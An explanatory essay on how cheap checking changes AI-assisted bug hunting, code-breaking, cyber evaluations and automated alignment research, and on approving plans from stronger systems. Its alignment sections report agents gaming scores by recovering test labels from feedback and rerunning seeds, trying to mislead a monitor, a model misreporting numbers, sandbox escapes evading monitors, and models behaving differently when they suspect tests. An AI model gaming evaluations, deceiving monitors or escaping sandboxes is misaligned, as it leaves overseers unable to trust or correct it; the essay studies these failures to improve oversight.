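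Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, including the first set. It found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. While reading the other reports, however, he found one that described a similar, real flaw he had not known about. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

One reader commented that Heelan had technically made the discovery himself, by going through the model's output. Heelan replied by comparing language models to fuzzing, and wrote that 99% nonsense would not matter to someone who could verify the results. In this experiment, he could verify them only by reading them himself.

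### What a real find costs

Suppose each report costs *s* to produce and *c* to confirm. If the precision is *π*, a searcher needs 1/*π* reports on average to get one real flaw, so

cost per real find = (*s* + *c*)/*π*

The value of *s* includes runs that report nothing. In Heelan's first test, 100 runs gave 36 reports, or about 2.8 runs per report. Confirming reports usually takes more resources than generating them, because it takes an expert's time. With one real flaw in every 50 reports and an hour to confirm each report, finding a real flaw takes 50 hours of confirmation.

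Now suppose a computer can test each report by trying to trigger the flaw. The test costs *a*, works for a share *t* of the real flaws, and never works for a false report. A person looks only at the reports that pass. The cost becomes

(*s* + *a*)/(*πt*) + *c*

Precision no longer affects the expert's time. The table assumes that an expert needs an hour per report and that a test takes one minute and works for every real flaw.

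| Precision | Expert time per find, no test | Expert time per find, with test | Computer time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4.5 hours | 1 hour | 4.5 minutes |
| 2% | 50 hours | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 hours | 1 hour | 17 hours |

If the test works for only half of the real flaws, each find takes twice as much searching and testing, but still one hour of the expert's time.

An automatic test could easily miss the flaw that o3 found, because triggering it depends on the exact timing of two connections. According to o3's report, the flaw could either crash the system or let an attacker take control of it, depending on the timing. Someone who wants control would need to show that the flaw provides it, because a crash alone would be a false positive.

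### Why curl stopped paying for reports

The person who writes a report is not always the one who has to check it. Many software projects run a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. If a project pays $1,000 for each real flaw and only 1% of someone's reports are right, each report earns $10 on average, which may well be more than it costs to have a model write one. The maintainers have to check 100 reports for every real flaw.

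The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, faced this problem. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that they received seven submissions within sixteen hours in January 2026, and 20 so far that year. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, had already tried asking people to declare any AI use, banning offenders and publicly shaming them. He closed the bounty at the end of that month.

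Some of the reports were useful. According to a news report quoted in the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Ending the bounty also removed the reward for reports like these.

A project could instead require each report to include a demonstration of the flaw. This would shift most of the work of checking back to the sender, who would have to find an input that triggers the flaw. The maintainers would still have to run a stranger's code, so they would need an isolated computer. They would also lose reports of real flaws that are hard to trigger.

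### Factors that anyone can multiply

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to make a larger number. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such larger numbers and challenged people to factor them. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition posted a 130-digit number online and said that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number on the list. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that anyone could confirm this with a single division.

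Cook (2026) printed both factors of RSA-260 in *New RSA number factored*. They end in 581 and 379, and 581 × 379 = 220,199, whose last three digits match those of RSA-260. A wrong pair could pass this partial check by luck, but not the full multiplication.

Lu's account of how he found the factors was much harder to check. He credited "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke. Scientific American first reported that he had apparently not used AI, though it mentioned conflicting reports. kjfriedo later reported in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that graphics processors and AI agents had helped. The factorisation was certain throughout, because the check does not depend on where the factors came from.

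Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of an 896-bit number, which he found with Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The search took ten days and used as much computation as one GPU would do in about 30 years. A laptop can multiply the factors to confirm the result in less than a thousandth of a second.

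An exact checker makes successes easy to recognise but does not make them easier to find. Cook estimates that factoring a 2048-bit key, the minimum size experts now recommend, would take about ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers such keys too large for ordinary computers to factor.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on old 1024-bit keys cheaper. Keys of 2048 bits remain secure. Estimates of what a larger attack would cost are claims that multiplying two numbers cannot confirm.

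### One attack that runs and one that cannot

Two results from July 2026 show how much effort a demonstration saves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview developed for about $100,000 each.

The first is an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US government standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher not expert in this kind of cryptography. For HAWK's smallest version, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

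The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so a sceptic can create a key, run the attack without giving it the key, and compare the result with the original. Mythos Preview built such a test to convince itself and the researcher. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. The attack is still impractical for larger keys, so the claim about them rests on mathematics and cannot be tested by recovering one.

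A search can wrongly reject a good idea before anyone tests it, even when the final check is easy to run. One of the agents working on HAWK dismissed the main idea as infeasible, and a second agent then found a way to make it work.

The second attack targets a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The full cipher scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the attack works on seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but it requires about 2^105 encrypted messages, so nobody can run it. Mythos Preview found it in a week. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct, including several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography and preparing the paper.

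It took that much work to confirm one correct claim. If only one claim in ten were correct and each took as long to check, each correct one would require almost twenty researcher-months of checking. A computer-checked proof could replace some of this work, provided the formal statement described the attack correctly.

Anthropic now expects human checking to hold back cryptography research. The Hacker News (2026) drew the same conclusion from the AES result. It also describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released that month. Five models broke 65–86% of the easier ciphers in the set and six to twelve of the full-strength ones. If models can produce attacks at this rate, attacks that can be run will be much easier to sort into valid and invalid than those that exist only on paper.

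Anthropic's later results include an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. It recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers are much more confident in it than in attacks they cannot run, since they can choose a random key and watch the attack recover it. Running the attack proves that it works on the keys tried, but they still don't know exactly how many messages it needs or why some keys are harder to recover. An attacker with one target needs only a working attack, while a scientific paper also has to address these questions.

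In November, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) covered a cryptography result that Anthropic had not yet published. Cryptographers described it as real but theoretical, and one at MIT said it would not threaten today's encryption. Without a paper or a demonstration, the public had even less evidence to assess and could only rely on the experts' judgement.

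### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into computer networks it builds for the purpose. In the simpler tests, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a "flag". In the larger ones, it has to take over the network. The model cannot pass by writing a convincing report, because the goal is a network state that the testers can check.

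The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version also cleared the institute's other network, which the first version failed to complete.

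The institute then built harder networks and planted no route into the hardest, called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, also reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that organisations must reassess their resilience.

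GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. Every run succeeded, and the testers could see that it had, so this is also roughly the cost per success. That cost would be much higher if the model had returned fifty reports of possible ways to break in and someone had to try them.

The models almost certainly reached the goal, but it is less clear what would happen elsewhere. A setup error gave them extra access at the start, and the network had no active defenders. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the public versions to do.

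### What defenders gain

Defenders can run the same searches and tests, often with advantages. They have the source code, can copy their whole system, and can start before anyone else has access to it. The HAWK attack came while the scheme was still a candidate, so no users had to replace it. In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation.

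But a defender who has confirmed a flaw still has to write a patch, test it and get people to install it, and an attacker can use the flaw in the meantime. When automatic tests make flaws much easier to confirm, patching becomes the slow part. Anthropic notes that the people who sort, verify and fix software flaws are already struggling to keep up with what models find.

A patch also can't be demonstrated as convincingly as a flaw, because a wrong patch can still pass the test that used to fail, as GenProg's did. Heelan, for example, proposed a fix for the first kernel flaw and realised it was insufficient only when he read o3's report on the second. Some of o3's reports from the first test had already pointed out the problem, but so many of the reports were false that he doubted he would have read them carefully enough to notice.

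A working attack proves that a flaw exists, so defenders can easily confirm particular flaws, which helps them remove those flaws. They still don't know how many remain, because no number of failed attacks proves that a program has none.

### Attacks that cannot be rehearsed

Some attackers have no copy of the target to practise on, so their first full test is the attack itself. A company's network may contain unusual equipment and security software that outsiders know nothing about, and an attack on industrial machinery may depend on hardware that the attacker cannot buy.

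Failed attempts on a real target can also alert its defenders. In the 32-step simulation, a model lost nothing by triggering an alarm. If it succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in seven tries. Suppose instead that each failure has a chance *d* of getting the attacker locked out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

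where *p* is the chance of success per attempt. This is the precision formula with *t* = 1 and *d* in place of *f*.

| Chance that a failure ends the attack (*d*) | Chance of ever succeeding, with *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

In other attacks, the attacker learns only later whether the attack worked. A spy who wants to stay in a network for months can see that the access still works, but not whether the defenders have noticed and are watching. The files the spy finds may be decoys, like the false passwords that Juels and Rivest proposed. Someone who secretly alters software for later use may not learn for years whether the change survived. An automatic search needs feedback sooner, so it has to use a substitute test, such as whether a particular security product raises an alarm, and that test can be wrong.

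These obstacles matter most to attackers who need many attempts. A model that succeeds the first time, as both Astra models did on Zero Energy, gives defenders no failures to learn from. But no one was defending the network in those runs, so they do not show how often a first attempt would succeed against active defenders.

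## Alignment research graded by an automatic score

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers can now hand some of this work to AI agents, which propose training methods, test them and keep the ones that score best. If the score is flawed, the researchers may rely on a method that doesn't make AI systems safer.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment of this kind that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine agents powered by Claude Opus 4.6 worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

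### How the score worked

The teacher model had half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. In the main task, the student decided which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and the agents looked for ways to train a good student from these labels.

Their score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

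The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 65% of the time has a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour. In the example above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

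The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also did worse when the researchers didn't give each one its own vague starting direction. All nine soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, instead of four times.

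### Scoring well without solving the problem

The researchers had built two other tasks, in which the student judged whether answers to mathematics problems or pieces of code were correct. Across the experiment, Wen and colleagues found four ways in which agents raised the score without finding a better way to learn from a weak teacher:

- *Patterns in the data.* The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. On the coding task, agents grouped the solutions by which AI model seemed to have written them, then worked out which groups were more often correct.
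- *Lucky random seeds.* Training involves random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed. An agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.
- *Answers from the score.* Agents changed individual predictions and watched whether the score went up or down.
- *Running the code.* Agents wrote tests for the code that the student was supposed to judge, ran them, and used the results as labels.

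Running the code is a sensible way to check whether it works. It counts as a shortcut here only because the researchers wanted a method for cases where no such test exists.

The researchers had not predicted these shortcuts, though they had tried to make the tasks hard to exploit. For example, they had collected the coding solutions from several AI models so that one model's style would not give the answer away. But some of those models wrote correct code more often than others, so which model wrote a solution became a clue to whether it was correct. When the researchers patched the tasks, the agents found new shortcuts.

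Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. The researchers also ran the main search on the chat task because it was the hardest of the three to exploit.

### What a single number reveals

The agents never saw the correct test labels. They sent predictions to a server and got back only the PGR, but even that is enough to reveal the labels.

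Suppose the test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and the teacher and the ceiling are 20 percentage points apart. One more right answer raises the PGR by 0.005, so an agent that changes a single prediction and resubmits can tell from the new score which answer is right.

The agents did this for the five questions that their model was least sure about. If the model was only guessing on those, learning the answers would correct two or three of them and add about 0.01 to the PGR. With a thousand more submissions, an agent could recover every label without training a student. Submitting all the correct labels would give a PGR of 2 in this example, which would look suspicious, but the agent could submit just enough of them to score 0.97.

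Rounding the score slows this down but doesn't prevent it. An agent can look for a set of predictions just below the point where the score rounds up, so that one more right answer changes the rounded score.

An agent that chooses lucky seeds exploits the same feedback without learning any particular label. If 100 seeds give equally good models and luck shifts each PGR by about 0.03, the best score will be about 0.075 too high on average, and this advantage will disappear on new questions.

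Limiting the number of submissions worked only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, they used their submissions more carefully but still took the same shortcuts.

Wen and colleagues call their test data "held-out" because the students did not train on it. But the agents used scores on this data to choose their methods, so it was not a held-out check on their search. The researchers acknowledge that it was in effect a validation set. The 0.97 may therefore include some luck, and they do not estimate how much.

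The tests also included data of a different kind from the training data, which often exposes a model that has learned a superficial pattern, but some of the shortcuts still worked. For instance, the mathematics test used problems from another competition, but the most common answer was probably still the right one. Different data exposes a shortcut only if the pattern the shortcut relies on no longer holds.

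### What carried over to other models and tasks

Better evidence comes from tasks that were not used in the search. The researchers applied two ideas from the chat task to mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods.

| | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Best idea | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Another leading idea | 0.75 | Worse than no method |

The best idea worked on both tasks, and its lower score, 0.47, was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other idea relied on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

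The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data about which replies people find helpful. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this idea as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. So nobody has reported a production trial of the method that reached 0.97.

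The idea was to estimate which of the teacher's labels were wrong and correct them before training, partly by asking the untrained student which reply it preferred. Wen and colleagues explain that Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect this was because they only had the model choose A or B in a single word. Letting it reason first might have produced a clearer preference.

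They also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. Such a method may really have taught the small student to learn from a weak teacher, so it isn't a false positive in the way that guessing the most common answer is. It may still be useless to a researcher who needs it for another model. One trial of one idea can't show whether a failure came from the method or from the researchers' version of it.

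### A second study with stronger checks

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had better results. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the behaviour out of a small model.

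An agent wrote a short paper describing its method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and handed it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator tested the model on three to five public benchmarks and calculated what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is only 43%. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

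Several features of this design deal with the shortcuts from April.

| Shortcut in April | What the later study did about it |
|---|---|
| Patterns in the data | Scored each method on several benchmarks from different sources and withheld another |
| Lucky random seeds | Looked for deliberate re-runs afterwards |
| Answers from the score | Had agents submit a trained model instead of predictions, and never showed them the test questions |
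| Bypassing the intended method | Had an AI monitor read the code before training |

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were trying to improve, but knew nothing about the withheld one. The evaluator kept it in a user account that the agents could not read.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. Nobody had used that benchmark to pick the top method, so the result is evidence of a real improvement, though not necessarily one as large as the scores suggest.

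Chen and colleagues then used the withheld benchmark to choose among the leading methods for two further tests. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all comparisons under Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and tries to provoke a model over several turns. These scenarios did not use the benchmarks' formats, so a model that had only learned to recognise benchmark questions would probably have failed them.

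Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When the researchers had agents improve the score on just one, the gains did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours that people worked on. But the 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so the optimizer's curse inflates their score.

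The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human ideas closed 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20%.

In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This suggests such methods can work on a production model, where the April idea had failed. However, the score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise came from Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

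### What the checks could miss

The evaluator also had to reject methods that made a model less capable, because a model that refuses everything can look very safe. It compared each trained model with the original on three tests and rejected any model whose 95% confidence interval on at least one test was entirely below the original's interval. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a score could fall by about 11 to 13 points before the model was rejected.

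The search used much of this slack. On a test of following precise instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten scores would rarely fall by chance. The method for reducing reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues accept that their check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. Anthropic's claim in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is too generous.

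The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. It found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In ten, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its plans. Some of the 39 involved more than one of these.

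Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and none became a reported result. That one was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. Re-running was the only trick that succeeded, and its effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary searching, which also selects for luck.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its own monitor caught most attempts, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning.

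*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

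AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

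Even a perfect monitor would not help with bad behaviour that no benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They expect others to appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would allow far fewer attempts than 30-minute training runs do. Where there is no clear score, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments.

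### When a model suspects a test

Developers also use safety tests to choose between models and to decide whether to release one. This works only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test.

In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and is suspicious in 96% of tests. It will misbehave in only 0.4% of tests. A second model never suspects a test and misbehaves in 2% of situations, both in tests and in use. A developer who chooses by test results will pick the first model, which misbehaves five times as often in use, and running more tests would only make the developer more confident in that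 choice.

This differs from an ordinary false positive because the judge may score every reply correctly. The mistake is to assume that a model that behaved well during the test will behave the same way elsewhere.

The usual remedies therefore don't help much. A person who rereads the replies will agree that they are safe, and so will a panel of other judges. A withheld benchmark helps only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test too. Comparing episodes with and without suspicion is also difficult when 96% of them contain it, because only about 20 in 500 would be without it, and those might differ from the rest in other ways.

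A search can make the problem worse by favouring training methods that make a model better at noticing tests. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their trial on Opus 4.8 by rejecting any method that increased the model's awareness of being evaluated. This protection depends on measuring awareness accurately, and a model can be aware of a test without saying so.

The 96% figure shows how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was, or whether it then acted differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, which Anthropic based on the model's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts, awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that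 Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

The direct evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when tested would be expected to do better there. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description of the purpose and a false one shifted the results in opposite directions.

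A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests the opposite. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7%, but it hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. The two results may also be compatible, because the added line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured.

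Fable 5.2 was sometimes dishonest in the other tests too. The automatic checker marked a few runs as cheating, and Peralice nearly overruled it because the model's explanations were so plausible. A closer look showed that the checker was right, since the code contained different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software during a security test. In the replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real. A model that attacks because it wrongly thinks it is in a simulation could make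 the same mistake when deployed.

A model's good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, and better judges cannot make that evidence stronger. Developers need to know how the model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test, and the most direct evidence comes from real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its tests and real use, but a new model has no records of real use until people start using it.

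## Approving plans written by a stronger system

Anthropic found that AI agents can beat experienced researchers' ideas when a benchmark scores the results, but many important decisions have no such score. In those cases, developers could ask a capable AI for plans or safety research and act only on what people or weaker AI models approve. The AI is then the generator and the reviewers are the checker. This approach is appealing because the AI does the hard thinking while people keep a veto.

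The argument against relying on this veto has four premises:

1. The search covers a very large range of plans.
2. Reviewers would approve some bad plans.
3. The search can reach some of those bad plans.
4. Reviewers rate them at least as highly as the good plans.

If all four conditions hold, the approved plan may well be bad. The ratings matter because a bad plan does no harm if reviewers prefer a good one.

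### Siren worlds

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a secretly malicious superintelligent AI that designs possible futures and shows them to people, who choose whether to bring one about. The AI has to be honest at every step, so it can do harm only through its choice of which futures to show.

People inspect each future as thoroughly as they can, but a future contains far more than anyone could inspect. The AI can therefore design one that passes every test but has as much suffering as possible where nobody will look. Armstrong called this a *siren world*. He imagined one that the inspector finds frightening at first. The inspector then seems to learn something profound about goodness from it, and finds a new reason to approve after each doubt.

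The argument holds without the malicious AI. If such an AI could design a siren world, then siren worlds are among the possible futures, and a search through all possible futures could find one that nobody designed.

Good futures may well outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world has to hide its suffering, which takes extra work. Armstrong therefore added a second danger, *marketing worlds*, which are the futures that do best under inspection. Looking good can conflict with being good, because really happy people don't spend their days announcing it to possible observers, but puppets could. Adding more tests only leads the search to futures that pass those tests too.

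Armstrong's remedy is to search less. Suppose one random plan in a thousand is good, one in a trillion is a trap that reviewers would rate above every good plan, and reviewers reject everything else.

| Plans compared | Chance that the top-rated plan is a trap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 33 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1 trillion | 63% |
| 10 trillion | over 99.99% |

The second row is Armstrong's example of 25 yes-or-no decisions, which give 2^25 possible futures. He adds the condition that none of the decisions hands control to an AI that itself searches for approval.

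Taking the first plan that reviewers approve is safer still. In this example, that plan has a one in a billion chance of being a trap, however long the search runs. But this works only because good plans are far more common than traps. If, on a harder problem, one plan in a trillion were a real solution and one in a million only looked like one, the first approved plan would almost always be bad.

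### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky's more general version of the argument, described on Arbital, is called *Goodhart's curse*. It combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring option to have too high a score. In one example, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five would each gain $10, and the errors in the agent's estimates of these have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, but the errors in its estimates of these have a standard deviation of $100. One of the losing actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time.

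Yudkowsky expects the problem to get worse as AIs become more capable. A more capable system compares more plans, including kinds nobody considered when defining its goal, so it can find smaller errors in the definition.

One possible fix is to make the AI uncertain about what people want, and cautious wherever it is uncertain. Yudkowsky replies that this protection can fail as the AI learns more. Suppose the AI's instructions define human values in terms of human brains. While it knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as useful evidence. After studying brains in detail, it may conclude that giving everyone heroin best satisfies the definition, and further objections would no longer change that conclusion.

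However, errors in the ratings are not enough to produce the curse. In the earlier examples with normally distributed errors, the top-rated candidate was still the best choice. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse.

This makes the fourth premise the least certain. According to Kwa and colleagues, it holds when errors have heavy tails, but nobody knows whether reviewers' errors about plans do.

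### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the single question of how easy it is to check a solution. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate alignment research to AI.

Christiano points out that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. He didn't know to look for them when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. One reader replied that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good features they had missed, and that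 a purchase can be worthwhile even if the product could be better.

In an earlier exchange, Wentworth had pointed out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Christiano answered that a customer doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. If a contractor delivers one whose behaviour is unclear, the customer can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

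Wentworth objected that this fails against someone who looks for programs that seem clear but aren't. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss some errors. If missing one were punishable by death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under the same rule nobody would be competent to write papers either.

Christiano's main answer was that other AI systems can help with the checking. A security flaw in a large program may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. After looking at entries to a contest for writing harmful code that looks innocent, he thought lay people could quickly recognise the tricks once they knew where to look. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, makes the same case for having one language model point out possible bugs in another's code.

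Wentworth doubted that a lack of counterexamples proved much, since people would mostly fail to notice them. He also mentioned jury trials, whose unreliability suggests that ordinary people often can't tell when a lawyer has found a real flaw in the other side's case.

Help with finding flaws works best when someone can demonstrate the flaw, but a reviewer who claims that a ten-year plan will fail has no test to run. Most of o3's reports on the Linux kernel were false alarms, and reviewers of a plan would have to tell real flaws from false alarms by judgement alone.

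Neither side claims that reviewers catch every bad plan, so the second premise stands, but they disagree about how many get past. Christiano's standard for delegation is a meaningful chance of catching a bad result. That chance is often enough to deter a person, who can lose a job or a reputation, but a rejection is a smaller penalty for a search that can then submit another plan. If reviewers independently catch each bad plan 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of 22 bad plans gets through is about 90%. Limiting resubmissions reduces this risk, as does withdrawing a system after it submits a deceptive plan.

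Sending back anything unclear also lowers the false positive rate, but reviewers then reject good plans they cannot follow. If every good plan for a problem is hard to follow, they approve nothing. Wentworth still gives a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most alignment work to AI, although he doesn't expect this to usually work.

### Systems that do not search for approval

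Alex Turner agrees that reviewers could not withstand a powerful search for whatever they rate highest. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand such a search by an equally intelligent system, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the system. But he objects that a capable AI doesn't have to search this way.

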